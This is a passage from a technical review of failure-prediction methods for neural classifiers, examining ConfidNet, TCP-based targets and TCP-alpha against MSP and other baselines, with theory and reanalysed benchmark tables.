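over a chosen set of weighting functions w, each with values between −1 and 1. A w that is 1 for X-rays from one hospital and 0 for all others would measure whether p is too high or too low at that hospital, scaled by how common its X-rays are.

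For a set F of loss predictors, the theorem is

½ · (largest advantage in F) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(largest advantage in F′)

F′ extends F with mixtures of each predictor and the classifier's own estimate. The weights are w = (f − H(p)) · H′(p) for each f in F, where H′ is the slope of H.

The proof turns on an identity for proper losses:

ℓ(y, p) − H(p) = (y − p) · H′(p)

The left side is the part of the loss that the classifier's own estimate, H(p), misses. A predictor f can improve on H(p) only if its corrections, f − H(p), tend to have the same sign as this missing part. The product (f − H(p)) · H′(p) · (y − p) is then positive on average, which is a multicalibration error. Conversely, if a set of corrections gives an error of size β, adding β times those corrections to H(p), like a step of gradient descent, reduces the mean squared error by at least β².

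For both kinds of input with softmax probabilities (0.95, 0.05), the classifier's own estimate of its squared loss is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. That is correct for the first kind, but the second kind's actual average loss is 0.2725. If the two kinds are equally common, the best loss predictor has an advantage of ½ × 0.225² ≈ 0.025. The multicalibration error it reveals is also 0.025, which is within the theorem's limits of 0.013 and 0.16.

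What a loss predictor can gain depends on the information it has:

| Information available to the loss predictor | Fault in the classifier that it can exploit |
|---|---|
| The classifier's output | Overall miscalibration |
| The output and the input | Miscalibration on groups definable from the input |
| The output, the input and a representation of it | Miscalibration on groups definable from the representation |

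ConfidNet belongs at the third level, with an internal representation, because it takes the classifier's own features as input. These features contain no information that isn't in the image, but a small network can use them without having to compute them. A representation can also be external, such as another model's features or a patient's medical history, and may then contain information that was not available to the classifier.

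The theorem implies that if any such add-on predicts the loss much better than the classifier does, the classifier's own probabilities could be improved, and the add-on shows where. Gollakota and colleagues conclude that a loss-prediction branch ideally has little left to add at the end of training. This doesn't rule out ConfidNet, which assumes the classifier must stay as it is, but it is a reason to consider retraining or correcting the classifier instead when that is allowed.

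### From predicted loss to predicted TCP

TCP is not a proper score. Corbière and colleagues connect it with proper scoring rules through cross-entropy, which is proper, but TCP is the exponential of negative cross-entropy, and taking the exponential doesn't preserve properness. If two classes have true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a classifier that outputs those probabilities has an average TCP of 0.58, while one that outputs 1 and 0 averages 0.70. Gollakota and colleagues extend their theory to losses that aren't proper, provided that consistently replacing one output with another can't reduce the loss. This condition usually fails when the loss is 1 − TCP, because replacing every 0.7 with 1 would reduce it.

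There is a way round this through the Brier score, the multiclass version of squared loss, which is proper. It adds up the squared differences between the softmax probabilities and a label vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying out the squares gives

Brier = 1 − 2·TCP + Σ_k p_k²

so TCP = (1 + Σ_k p_k² − Brier)/2

A confidence network that can compute the softmax probabilities can also compute the sum of their squares, so predicting TCP is the same task as predicting the Brier score, apart from a known shift and a change of scale and sign. For two classes, the theorem therefore applies fully to TCP, with DOCTOR's g as the classifier's own estimate of TCP. The theorem as stated doesn't cover more than two classes, although Gollakota and colleagues say that many of their results extend to that case. The formula for c* also suggests that the result extends, since the learned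 score differs from g by Σ_k p_k (q_k − p_k), which is zero wherever the softmax probabilities are correct.

As targets, TCP and squared loss also share a weakness that right-or-wrong labels don't have. At p = 1/2, the squared loss is 1/4 whichever label occurs, so there is nothing to predict, however wrong p may be. Likewise, a two-class answer with an MSP of 0.51 has a learned score between 0.49 and 0.51, whatever its real chance of being right.

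A more serious limit is that the theorem concerns squared error, not ranking. In the running example, a predictor that uses only the classifier's output can learn that answers with an MSP of 0.95 have an average loss of 0.16. This captures half of the available advantage in squared error but still gives the two kinds of input the same score. A confidence network can therefore have a lower squared error than the classifier's own estimate without detecting any more errors.

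Rabanser and Papernot try to close this gap for right-or-wrong loss, using 1 − MSP as the classifier's own estimate. They conclude that if the best advantage is A, the ranking error of MSP is at most √(2A) at every coverage. Their proof omits a division by coverage, so the bound can fail when coverage is low. Suppose the top 20% of answers all have an MSP of 0.9, but half of them are always right and the other half are right 80% of the time, while MSP is exact for all other answers. A system that keeps 10% of answers, choosing at random among the tied ones, is 90% accurate when it could have been 100% accurate, so the ranking error is 0.1. The best advantage is 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002, and √(2A) is only 0.063. Dividing 2A by the coverage c gives √(2A/c), which is 0.2 here and is a valid bound if A is the advantage of the best possible predictor. With this correction, a small advantage means that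 MSP's order is close to ideal, except at low coverage.

Two sets of experiments broadly agree with the theory. Gollakota and colleagues tested six types of classifier on tabular data about credit defaults and bank marketing. They measured calibration error in 13 to 15 subgroups per dataset and trained four types of loss predictor. The loss predictors' advantage was larger when the worst subgroup's calibration error was higher. Logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks were already well calibrated, and the loss predictors gained almost nothing for them.

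Rabanser and Papernot's test is closer to ConfidNet. They trained small networks on the penultimate features of a ResNet-18 image classifier to predict whether the classifier was right or wrong, using held-out images, and repeated this at each stage of the classifier's training. These networks' advantage over 1 − MSP hardly changed during training on CIFAR-10, but it grew considerably on CIFAR-100 and even more on StanfordCars, which has 196 car models. The paper plots only the change in this advantage since the first pass through the data, not its total size. Part of the growth may be ordinary overconfidence that doesn't change how images rank by confidence. However, temperature scaling, which is meant to remove such overconfidence, did not stop the growth on CIFAR-100 or StanfordCars.

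## The original experiments on images and road scenes

In theory, a confidence network can beat MSP when a classifier is overconfident on some inputs and not on others, but the size of the gain on real images has to be measured. Corbière and colleagues first measured it in their NeurIPS 2019 paper, which gives one score per method and no measure of variation. The journal version gives the average and spread of scores over five runs, so its figures are better evidence.

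### Six networks and three rivals

The original experiments used five image classifiers and one segmentation network, all small by today's standards. A perceptron with a single hidden layer of 100 units and a small convolutional network each classified MNIST digits. Another small convolutional network classified the house numbers in SVHN, and VGG-16 was used for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For the CamVid road scenes, the segmentation network was SegNet, which assigns every pixel to one of 11 classes.

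The experiments compared ConfidNet with three other methods. The first was MSP. The second was Monte Carlo dropout, with the entropy of the averaged probabilities as the score. This method differs from MSP in both the probabilities it uses and how it summarises them, so when it does worse than MSP, either difference could be the cause.

The third baseline was Trust Score, which Jiang and colleagues had proposed in 2018. It compares a picture with the training examples, without using the softmax. The score is the distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the predicted class. If the classifier answers "dog" for a picture that lies 2 units from the dogs and 3 units from the cats, its nearest other class, the Trust Score is 1.5. If the picture lay closer to the cats than to the dogs, the score would be below 1.

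The table gives AUPR-Error in per cent, with the spread over five runs. The CamVid row comes from *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*. A random score would have an AUPR-Error roughly equal to the error rate in the second column.

| Dataset and network | Error rate | MSP | Monte Carlo dropout | Trust Score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, perceptron | 2.0 | 47.25 ± 1.67 | 40.98 ± 1.24 | 52.13 ± 1.79 | 59.72 ± 1.90 |
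| MNIST, convolutional | 0.9 | 36.08 ± 3.60 | 42.12 ± 5.52 | 33.47 ± 3.82 | 45.45 ± 3.75 |
| SVHN, convolutional | 4.6 | 46.20 ± 0.50 | 45.15 ± 1.29 | 44.77 ± 1.30 | 48.64 ± 1.08 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 7.8 | 48.37 ± 0.69 | 48.08 ± 0.99 | 41.80 ± 1.97 | 53.72 ± 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 34.0 | 71.30 ± 0.41 | 71.88 ± 0.72 | 66.77 ± 0.52 | 73.55 ± 0.57 |
| CamVid, SegNet | 14.7 | 48.53 ± 0.34 | 49.35 ± 0.30 | 20.42 ± 1.02 | 50.51 ± 0.26 |

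### How large the gains are

ConfidNet has the highest average in every row. Its lead over MSP is 12.5 points for the MNIST perceptron, 5.4 on CIFAR-10 and about 2 on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and CamVid. In each case the lead is at least twice the larger of the two spreads, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

ConfidNet's lead over the other methods is less secure in one case, the convolutional network on MNIST, where it is 3.3 points ahead of dropout. That is less than the spread of either method. The classifier made only about 90 errors on the 10,000 test images, so AUPR-Error can move by several points when a few of them change rank.

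ConfidNet's biggest lead over MSP also shrank between the two publications. In 2019 Corbière and colleagues reported an AUPR-Error of 57.37 for ConfidNet and 37.70 for MSP on the MNIST perceptron, a lead of nearly 20 points. In the journal version, ConfidNet's score is about the same, but MSP's is almost 10 points higher. The old MSP score is below the new average by more than five times the spread, so it came from either a very unlucky run or a different set-up. The leads on the other datasets changed much less.

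AUROC also improved, but by less than AUPR-Error, which is usually the more sensitive of the two when errors are rare. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 91.18 to 92.05, so the share of pairs in which a wrong answer ranked above a correct one fell from 8.8% to 8.0%. It rose from 85.85 to 87.17 on CIFAR-100 and from 97.28 to 97.89 for the MNIST perceptron. The gain on SVHN, from 92.93 to 93.15, is only about one and a half times the spread.

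The false-positive rate may be easier to interpret for someone who has to set a threshold. On CIFAR-10, a threshold that keeps 95% of the correct answers also accepts 49.2% of the errors with MSP and 45.1% with ConfidNet. The test set has roughly 800 errors, so ConfidNet accepts about 360 of them, about 33 fewer than MSP.

In the risk-coverage curves, the improvement is most visible when the system keeps 80% to 95% of its answers on CIFAR-10 and 86% to 96% on SVHN. Corbière and colleagues take this as a sign that ConfidNet identifies critical failures. A simpler explanation is that the error rates were 8% and 5%, so once a system has rejected a fifth of its answers, few errors remain to be detected with either score. The improvement is still useful, because most users would want to operate at high coverage.

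### Where dropout does better

In the journal version, ConfidNet outperforms the baselines on AUPR-Error and AUROC in every benchmark, but not on every measure reported. Corbière and colleagues omit this qualification when they summarise their approach as outperforming strong baselines in every benchmark. Dropout had a slightly lower false-positive rate than ConfidNet for the convolutional network on MNIST (5.03% against 5.32%, well within the spread). On CIFAR-100, dropout had a clearly lower AURC, at 101.4 thousandths against 108.5 for ConfidNet and 113.2 for MSP.

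Most of that last difference has nothing to do with ranking. AURC has an unavoidable part, which depends only on the error rate r:

lowest possible AURC ≈ r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

Subtracting the published excess AURC from AURC gives the AURC of a perfect ranking, which depends only on the classifier's error rate. It is 61.3 thousandths for ConfidNet and 55.0 for dropout, which correspond to error rates of about 33% and 31%. Averaging 100 runs therefore made the classifier more accurate, and this accounts for 6.3 of the 7.1 thousandths by which dropout leads in AURC. The remaining 0.7 is the difference in excess AURC, which is 46.45 for dropout and 47.15 for ConfidNet, and is smaller than the spread of either method.

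So on CIFAR-100 the two methods rank answers about equally well by this measure, and dropout is also more accurate. A user who can run the network 100 times per picture and is free to change its predictions might reasonably prefer dropout. The extra accuracy doesn't help if the predictions have to stay as they are.

### Road scenes

The CamVid experiment uses 367 road scenes for training, 101 for validation and 233 for testing. The test scenes contain about 40 million pixels, and SegNet misclassified 5.9 million of them. ConfidNet raised AUPR-Error from 48.53 to 50.51 and AUROC from 84.42 to 85.02. Dropout scored between those values on both metrics.

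Trust Score did very badly, with an AUPR-Error of 20.42 where a random score would get about 15, but the comparison was hardly fair. In segmentation every training pixel is a potential neighbour, and searching them all took too much computation, so Corbière and colleagues used a small random sample of pixels from each image. The result shows that Trust Score is impractical for this task, but not how well it would rank pixels with a full search.

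The gain over MSP is several times the published spread. That spread is slightly odd, because all four CamVid averages in Corbière's thesis are identical to the single figures from 2019, while nearly all the averages for the other datasets differ from their 2019 figures. Perhaps the 2019 figures for CamVid were already averages.

Corbière and colleagues also show a map of the misclassified pixels in one scene beside uncertainty maps from ConfidNet and MSP. ConfidNet gives higher confidence than MSP to pixels that SegNet classified correctly and lower confidence to those it misclassified, so the areas with errors stand out better. ConfidNet's AUPR-Error on this scene is less than a point higher, though, at 55.53 compared with 54.69 for MSP.

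The maps can look more different than the scores because a stronger contrast between high and low confidence makes a map clearer without changing how the pixels are ranked. Wherever ConfidNet is more confident than MSP about a correct pixel, it has overestimated TCP, as it did for the correctly classified SVHN digit.

### The distance to oracle TCP

The journal version's appendix also reports oracle TCP's scores on the same test sets, so readers can see how much of the oracle's advantage the network learned.

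| Dataset | MSP | ConfidNet | Oracle TCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 48.18 | 50.72 | 98.93 |
| CamVid | 48.53 | 50.51 | 99.92 |

These are AUPR-Error scores again, and the SVHN row uses the 2019 run. ConfidNet's score is 5% of the way from MSP's to the oracle's on SVHN and 4% on CamVid.

The SVHN counts show why the oracle does so well. Of the 1,186 errors, 857 had an MSP above 1/2, so a threshold of 1/2 on MSP would have accepted nearly three quarters of them. No error had an oracle TCP above 1/2. The guarantees don't cover values between 1/10 and 1/2, and 686 errors fell in that range, but only 206 of the 24,846 correct answers did.

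Corbière and colleagues write that their results confirm that TCP is an adequate criterion and that ConfidNet can learn it. The second claim is somewhat overstated. The oracle's score depends on the label, and nobody knows how close a network could get without it. But the histograms that motivated the method are a poor guide to the benefit a user can expect. For anything harder than MNIST, the gain of 2 to 5 points over MSP is a better guide.

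### Is TCP a better target than right or wrong?

Corbière and colleagues tested TCP as a target most directly by training the same network with three other losses. Binary cross-entropy trains the network to predict whether the answer is right, with a penalty of −log c for a right answer and −log(1 − c) for a wrong one. The focal loss is a variant that gives less weight to examples the network already scores well. The ranking loss penalises errors that score higher than correct answers in the same training batch.

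The table gives AUPR-Error followed by AUROC. They published no ranking-loss result for CamVid.

| Training loss | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CamVid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on TCP | 50.72 / 93.44 | 49.94 / 92.12 | 50.51 / 85.02 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 50.00 / 92.76 | 47.95 / 91.94 | 48.96 / 83.41 |
| Focal loss | 49.96 / 93.01 | 47.76 / 91.93 | 49.05 / 84.09 |
| Ranking loss | 48.11 / 92.90 | 44.04 / 91.49 | – |
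| None (MSP) | 48.18 / 93.20 | 45.36 / 91.53 | 48.53 / 84.42 |

TCP comes first in every column, but these are the 2019 figures and have no spreads, so it is hard to say how much its leads mean. ConfidNet's five-run spreads in the main comparison are a rough substitute. On SVHN, TCP leads cross-entropy by 0.72 and the spread is 1.08, so the lead could easily be chance. On CIFAR-10, the lead is 1.99 and the spread is 0.55. Two independent runs with that spread would typically differ by about 0.8, so the lead is probably real, though one run of each isn't much to go on. On CamVid, the lead is 1.55, which is six times the spread.

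The CIFAR-10 results also call for caution because ConfidNet's score rose from 49.94 in 2019 to an average of 53.72 in the journal version, and MSP's rose by 3 points. Whatever changed between the two rounds had more effect than the choice between TCP and cross-entropy. If all the losses were tested on one classifier, their order might well stay the same, but Corbière and colleagues reprinted the old comparison instead of repeating it.

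They suggest that TCP leads because its finer detail helps when errors are few. If so, the lead should be largest where training errors are scarcest. Based on the published accuracies, the classifier made about 600 training errors on CIFAR-10 and about 3,300 on SVHN. TCP's lead over cross-entropy is 1.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.72 on SVHN, which fits this explanation.

CamVid fits the explanation less well. SegNet got about 2.1 million training pixels wrong, which should be plenty, and TCP still leads by 1.55. But those pixels come from only 367 scenes, and neighbouring errors are nearly copies of each other, so the number of really different errors may be far smaller. If so, CamVid can't test the explanation either way. A related target, TCP divided by MSP, equals 1 for every correct answer and scored higher than TCP on CamVid (51.35), so at least the finer detail about correct answers wasn't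 necessary there.

The experiment also changes both the target and the loss function. TCP was trained with squared error and the right-or-wrong labels with cross-entropy, so part of the difference in results may come from the loss. Corbière and colleagues mention squared error on labels of 0 and 1 as an option, which would separate the two effects, but their results table doesn't include it. A caption in their appendix describes all the alternatives as based on TCP, which contradicts the main text. If the caption were correct, the comparison would provide no evidence about soft targets.

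The AUROC figures suggest a somewhat different account. Training with cross-entropy or the focal loss gave a lower AUROC than plain MSP on SVHN and CamVid. The ranking loss fell below MSP on both measures wherever it was tried, while squared error on TCP never fell below MSP. We would expect this if TCP helps mainly by letting the network fall back on MSP's ranking, while a network trained on right-or-wrong labels has to learn its whole ranking from the errors. The two accounts overlap, since both attribute the problem to the scarcity of errors, and these experiments can't separate them.

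### How much comes from fine-tuning

Corbière and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the first stage of training, with the encoder frozen, already gives significant improvements and that fine-tuning adds 1 to 2 points. The later figures in Corbière's thesis are less even. All scores are AUPR-Error.

| Dataset and network | MSP | First stage only | After fine-tuning | Share of the gain from the first stage |
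|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, perceptron | 47.25 | 58.42 | 59.72 | 90% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 36.08 | 44.54 | 45.45 | 90% |
| SVHN, convolutional | 46.20 | 48.49 | 48.64 | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 48.37 | 50.18 | 53.72 | 34% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.30 | 71.30 | 73.55 | 0% |
| CamVid, SegNet | 48.53 | 50.12 | 50.51 | 80% |

In the later round of experiments, the first stage scored the same as MSP on CIFAR-100 to two decimals. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error, and the 2019 figures show a small gain at this stage, from 71.99 to 72.68. But fine-tuning also produced most of the improvement on CIFAR-10, about three quarters of it in the 2019 round and two thirds in the later one.

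For the digit classifiers and SegNet, the method provides most of its benefit without fine-tuning. For VGG-16, the closest of these networks to a serious image classifier, most of the benefit requires fine-tuning a second encoder, which takes more computation. A possible but untested reason is that VGG-16 fitted its training images so closely (98.7% right on CIFAR-10) that its final features retain little about what makes a picture difficult, and fine-tuning recovers some of that information from earlier layers.

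If the second encoder matters so much, the improvement might come simply from having a bigger model. Corbière's thesis tests this by comparing ConfidNet with an ensemble of two classifiers, which takes about as much compute to run. The ensemble averages the two classifiers' probabilities and uses the MSP of the average as its score. ConfidNet did better than the ensemble on every image dataset. On CIFAR-10, AUPR-Error was 47.88 for one classifier, 48.81 for the ensemble and 54.00 for ConfidNet.

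The AUROC figures for the same three are 91.45, 92.26 and 92.39. The ensemble achieved most of ConfidNet's improvement, and the difference of 0.13 between them is well below the usual spread of about 0.3. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble had a lower AUPR-Error than the single classifier (70.52 against 71.39) but a higher AUROC (86.38 against 85.76).

One would expect that combination if the ensemble made fewer mistakes, which would put it at a disadvantage on AUPR-Error. The rule in Corbière's thesis against comparing different models on these measures applies here too. The comparison is still evidence that extra capacity alone doesn't produce ConfidNet's AUPR-Error. It doesn't show that a second confidence encoder is a better use of computation than a second classifier, because the measures used don't reward the ensemble for the extra answers it gets right. AURC would, but the comparison doesn't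 include it. As future work, the thesis suggests combining the two approaches by attaching a confidence network to each member of an ensemble.

### Training on pictures the classifier hasn't seen

Corbière and colleagues tried training the confidence network on the validation images, usually 10% of the training data. The results got worse on most datasets, even though using held-out images should remove the bias that comes from reusing the classifier's training set.

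The error counts below are estimates from the accuracies in the journal version, and the scores are AUPR-Error from 2019.

| Dataset and network | Errors in training set | Errors in held-out set | ConfidNet, training set | ConfidNet, held-out set | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, perceptron | 900 | 120 | 57.34 | 33.41 | 37.70 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 570 | 60 | 43.94 | 34.22 | 35.05 |
| SVHN, convolutional | 3,300 | 250 | 50.72 | 47.96 | 48.18 |
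| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 600 | unclear | 49.94 | 48.93 | 45.36 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2,000 | 1,700 | 73.68 | 73.85 | 71.99 |
| CamVid, SegNet | 2.1 million pixels | 1.4 million pixels | 50.28 | 50.15 | 48.53 |

(The count for CIFAR-10 is unclear because the published validation accuracy is 99.80%, which would mean ten errors in 5,000 images. The same classifier got 7.8% of the test images wrong, so either the figure is a misprint or the classifier had seen those images.)

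The five-run averages that Corbière and colleagues report in the journal version agree. They fall from 59.72 to 38.22 for the MNIST perceptron and rise from 73.55 to 73.82 on CIFAR-100.

On all three digit tasks, training the confidence network on held-out images gave worse results than not training one at all. There were fewer held-out examples, so the number of different errors fell from about 900 to about 120. A network with hundreds of thousands of weights can memorise 120 errors without learning what they have in common. The error rate doesn't explain the result, since the MNIST perceptron got 1.7% of its training images wrong and 2.1% of the held-out ones. Choosing the final version by its AUPR-Error on the validation images may have made the results worse, because that choice no longer protects against memorisation if the network also trains on those images.

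Held-out images should help most on CIFAR-100, because memorisation has badly inflated the classifier's probabilities on its training images. The classifier gets one in 22 training images wrong, compared with one in three images in use. The held-out set contains nearly as many errors as the training set, and they are the kind the classifier makes in use. Even so, the gain from using held-out images was 0.17 in 2019 and 0.27 in the journal version, both less than half the spread.

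The two effects may cancel, with more representative targets making up for the loss of 40,000 images. Alternatively, the inflation may be similar for easy and difficult pictures and so do little harm to the ranking. Training on 5,000 images from each set would distinguish these explanations, because only the memorisation would then differ, but the published comparison uses sets of very different sizes.

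The inflation shows in the expected calibration error (ECE), which on CIFAR-100 was 22.4% for MSP and 15.6% for ConfidNet. With temperature scaling, which uses held-out images, it was 5.2%. ConfidNet was also better calibrated than MSP on CIFAR-10 and CamVid, but worse on the digit datasets, where MSP's ECE was already no more than about 0.5%. Corbière and colleagues recommend temperature scaling for calibration.

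They also considered holding out more images to obtain more errors, but the classifier would then have less to learn from and perform worse. This matters when labelled data are limited, and it would have undermined the comparison with rivals that use the full training set. They expect held-out training to be most useful for classifiers of low or middling accuracy. They call the shortage of errors a clear limitation of the method and suggest producing more, either by heavily distorting the training images or through adversarial training, in which small deliberate changes to a picture make the classifier fail.

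## Altered targets that score wrong predictions lower

With TCP as the target, a correct answer can have a lower target than an error, because the two ranges overlap between 1/K and 1/2. In their 2019 paper, Corbière and colleagues also tried dividing TCP by MSP:

ratio target = p* / p̂

Here p* is TCP and p̂ is MSP, so every correct answer has a target of exactly 1. The cat photograph that the classifier mistook for a dog has a target of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

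When the classifier only narrowly favors the wrong class, however, the ratio is almost the same as for a correct answer. For example, if the wrong class has a probability of 0.51 and the true class 0.49, the ratio is 0.49/0.51 = 0.96.

Corbière and colleagues warned that the ratio might be harder to learn, since the network has to output one fixed value for all correct answers. The ratio's AUPR-Error was lower than TCP's on CIFAR-10 (48.78 against 49.94) but higher on CamVid (51.35 against 50.51). Both targets were trained with squared error, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between TCP and right-or-wrong labels, which also changed the loss. They attribute the difference to the number of errors, which is small on CIFAR-10 and large on CamVid, where every pixel is an example. That is plausible, because correct answers that all have the same target give the network no information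 about how to rank them. But these are single runs, and the gap of 1.16 on CIFAR-10 is not much larger than the typical difference between two runs of the same method.

### The trouble with near ties

The ratio also has a problem that more data wouldn't solve. A network trained on the ratio converges to the learned TCP score divided by MSP, by the averaging argument used earlier for TCP. This can help when the classifier is badly miscalibrated. In the earlier example, one answer has an MSP of 0.60 and is right 90% of the time, while another has an MSP of 0.95 and is right 70% of the time. TCP training scored them 0.58 and 0.68, ranking the less reliable answer higher. Dividing by MSP gives 0.97 and 0.72, which is the right order.

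The division does harm when the classifier is calibrated. The table shows the values that networks trained on each target would converge to when there are two classes. The last column is for a third target, TCP-alpha, with α = 1/12.

| MSP and real chance of being right | TCP | Ratio | TCP-alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.500 | 0.981 | 0.732 |
| 0.70 | 0.580 | 0.829 | 0.783 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.953 | 0.952 |

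The ratio scores an answer that is little better than a coin toss higher than one that is right 95% of the time. When the two classes are almost tied, the target is close to 1 whichever class is correct, so the network learns to predict about 1. Very overconfident classifiers produce few near ties, which may be why the ratio could still do well on CamVid.

### A penalty for errors only

Singh and colleagues designed TCP-alpha, published in August 2026, to deal with near ties. It keeps the target of 1 for correct answers and enlarges the denominator for errors:

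target for an error = p* / (p̂ + p* + α)

The user chooses the penalty α, which is zero or positive. With α = 1/12, the target for the near tie is 0.49/(0.51 + 0.49 + 0.083) = 0.452 instead of 0.96.

No error can have a target much higher than that. Suppose the two probabilities in the denominator add up to s. The wrong class has the larger one, so p* is less than s/2 and the target is less than (s/2)/(s + α). This limit rises with s, and s can't exceed 1, so

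target for an error < 1 / (2(1 + α))

The target for a wrong prediction is at most 0.5 with α = 0 and at most 0.462 with α = 1/12. Correct predictions have a target of 1, so with α = 1/12 the two groups are at least 0.538 apart. If α is fixed, this gap is the same for any number of classes. Singh and colleagues, however, set α to 1/K for K classes, so their ceiling for wrong predictions rises from 0.333 with two classes to 0.495 with a hundred.

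The altered targets differ from TCP mainly for correct predictions. *Explainable Deep Learning Analysis for Raga Identification in Indian Art Music* (Singh and Arora, 2024) shows a real error in which the true class had a probability of 0.26 and the chosen class 0.71. The target for this error is 0.26 under TCP, 0.37 under the ratio and 0.25 under TCP-alpha. When the probabilities are spread widely across the classes, TCP-alpha can even be higher than TCP for an error. For example, if the chosen class has a probability of 0.20 and the true class 0.15, TCP is 0.15 and TCP-alpha is 0.35.

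As α grows, the targets for errors shrink towards 0 and TCP-alpha turns into a right-or-wrong label. With unlimited data that would be ideal, since a model trained on right-or-wrong labels would learn the real chance of being right. A small α keeps some information about how close each error was, but introduces some distortion. With α = 1/12, the two three-class answers that TCP training put in the wrong order would still be in the wrong order. Their real chances of being right are 0.60 and 0.62, but they would score 0.75 and 0.70.

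### Separated targets, overlapping predictions

Singh and colleagues prove that the targets of correct answers and errors never overlap. As with oracle TCP, that separation depends on knowing the true label. For the coin-toss classifier described earlier, with α = 1/12, correct answers have a target of 1 and errors a target of 0.092, but a confidence network can do no better than output the average, 0.546, for every prediction.

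Right-or-wrong labels put a gap of 1 between correct and wrong predictions, which is larger than the gap TCP-alpha gives for any value of α, so separation can't be the whole reason for preferring TCP-alpha either. If TCP-alpha does better than right-or-wrong labels, it must be because a network learns more from it with the limited number of errors available.

### Identifying rāgas

The main test uses the rāga classifier described earlier, which makes about one error for every eight correct answers. Singh and Arora trained it on the 12 most frequent rāgas in a collection of 501 concert recordings totaling 191 hours. Each input is a 30-second clip represented as a chromagram, which shows how much energy each pitch class has at each moment. The chromagram is shifted so that the performer's tonic is always in the same place.

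The table gives the results of Singh and colleagues as percentages. "Ordinary" means plain squared-error regression, and "balanced" means the batches and class weights described earlier, with 20 errors in every 64 clips. The last column is the false-positive rate when 95% of the correct answers are kept.

| Score | Training | AUPR-Error | AUROC | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | none | 50.59 | 83.60 | 42.25 |
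| Energy | none | 56.87 | 86.25 | 37.50 |
| TCP | ordinary | 25.35 | 85.11 | 46.02 |
| Ratio | ordinary | 32.64 | 81.74 | 61.74 |
| TCP-alpha | ordinary | 74.30 | 91.26 | 53.68 |
| TCP | balanced | 83.13 | 97.37 | 12.24 |
| Ratio | balanced | 76.01 | 92.74 | 41.24 |
| TCP-alpha | balanced | 95.96 | 99.46 | 1.60 |

(The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. It takes the overall size of the logits into account, which the softmax discards.)

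TCP-alpha with balanced batches scores best on every measure. Under ordinary training, TCP-alpha beats MSP on AUPR-Error and AUROC but accepts more errors at the 95% threshold. MSP would therefore have been the better choice for someone who needed to keep nearly all correct answers.

### How much is due to the target

Changing the target from TCP to TCP-alpha adds 49 points of AUPR-Error under ordinary training but only 13 with balanced batches. Balancing the batches adds 58 points for TCP and 22 for TCP-alpha. Each change adds less once the other has been made. Balancing adds more than changing the target, both when each is made alone and when each is added to the other.

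In theory, repeating errors shouldn't matter so much. If a network learns from right-or-wrong labels and sees each error w times as often, then with unlimited data its output for an answer with a real chance q of being right changes from q to

q / (q + w(1 − q))

With w = 4, chances of 0.9 and 0.8 become 0.69 and 0.50. All the scores fall, but their order stays the same. Any improvement in ranking must therefore come from how a network learns from few errors.

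The class weights are another matter, because they can change the order. Singh and colleagues didn't test balanced batches without them, and two of their results suggest that the weights may be important. Simply adding copies of the errors to the training data, with no other change, cut the AUPR-Error of TCP-alpha from 74.30 to 29.91. They blame overfitting to the same few errors, but balanced batches repeat errors too. The other result comes from their trial of different batch mixes, all with TCP-alpha:

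| Errors in a batch of 64 | AUPR-Error | AUROC | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.09 | 95.08 | 39.36 |
| 15 | 97.41 | 97.50 | 10.62 |
| 20 | 95.96 | 99.46 | 1.60 |
| 25 | 89.21 | 98.14 | 7.53 |
| 30 | 82.19 | 98.25 | 7.63 |
| 40 | 73.69 | 97.31 | 10.17 |
| 50 | 52.81 | 95.19 | 13.28 |

An ordinary batch would contain about seven errors. Raising that to ten is a small change, but AUPR-Error is 17 points higher than under ordinary training. Either the class weights account for much of the gain or the results vary a lot from run to run. Singh and colleagues don't report the spread across runs, so it's impossible to tell which.

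They also compared TCP-alpha with label distribution smoothing, another way of handling rare targets. It smooths the counts of target values across similar values, then gives more weight to examples whose values are uncommon. This method had an AUPR-Error of 85.70, well above ordinary training and slightly above TCP with balanced batches.

### Were right-or-wrong labels given a fair chance?

On the rāga clips, a network trained on right-or-wrong labels had an AUPR-Error of 25.92. Singh and colleagues conclude that their continuous target is more informative than the labels. But they don't say that this network had balanced batches, and it is one of several alternatives to the balanced method, so it is fairer to compare it with ordinary training, where TCP scored 25.35 and TCP-alpha 74.30.

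That result is hard to explain. For correct answers, the ratio, TCP-alpha and right-or-wrong labels all have the same target, 1. For errors, TCP-alpha is lower than the ratio but higher than the label, which is 0. Yet it scored more than twice as high as either of them under ordinary training. Training on the labels used cross-entropy instead of squared error, which may explain part of TCP-alpha's lead over them, but the ratio had the same loss as TCP-alpha.

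Their trial of different penalties gives a better idea of how well right-or-wrong labels could work. With α = 5, the target for a wrong prediction is at most 0.083, so the targets are almost the same as labels of 0 and 1. Trained with balanced batches, this version had an AUPR-Error of 90.40, 7 points above TCP with the same batches. It seems that right-or-wrong labels would also have done well on rāgas with balanced batches and squared error.

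### Choosing the settings

The other penalties gave these results:

| α | AUPR-Error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.10 | 97.42 |
| 1/24 | 91.15 | 97.29 |
| 1/12 | 95.96 | 99.46 |
| 1/6 | 90.20 | 96.90 |
| 0.5 | 87.49 | 96.77 |
| 1 | 89.33 | 98.02 |
| 5 | 90.40 | 96.71 |

In Singh and colleagues' own figures, α = 0.5 is worse than α = 0 on both measures, although they write that every positive value outperformed α = 0. Apart from the peak at 1/12, the scores go up and down with no clear trend, as they would if α mattered little and results varied by chance from run to run.

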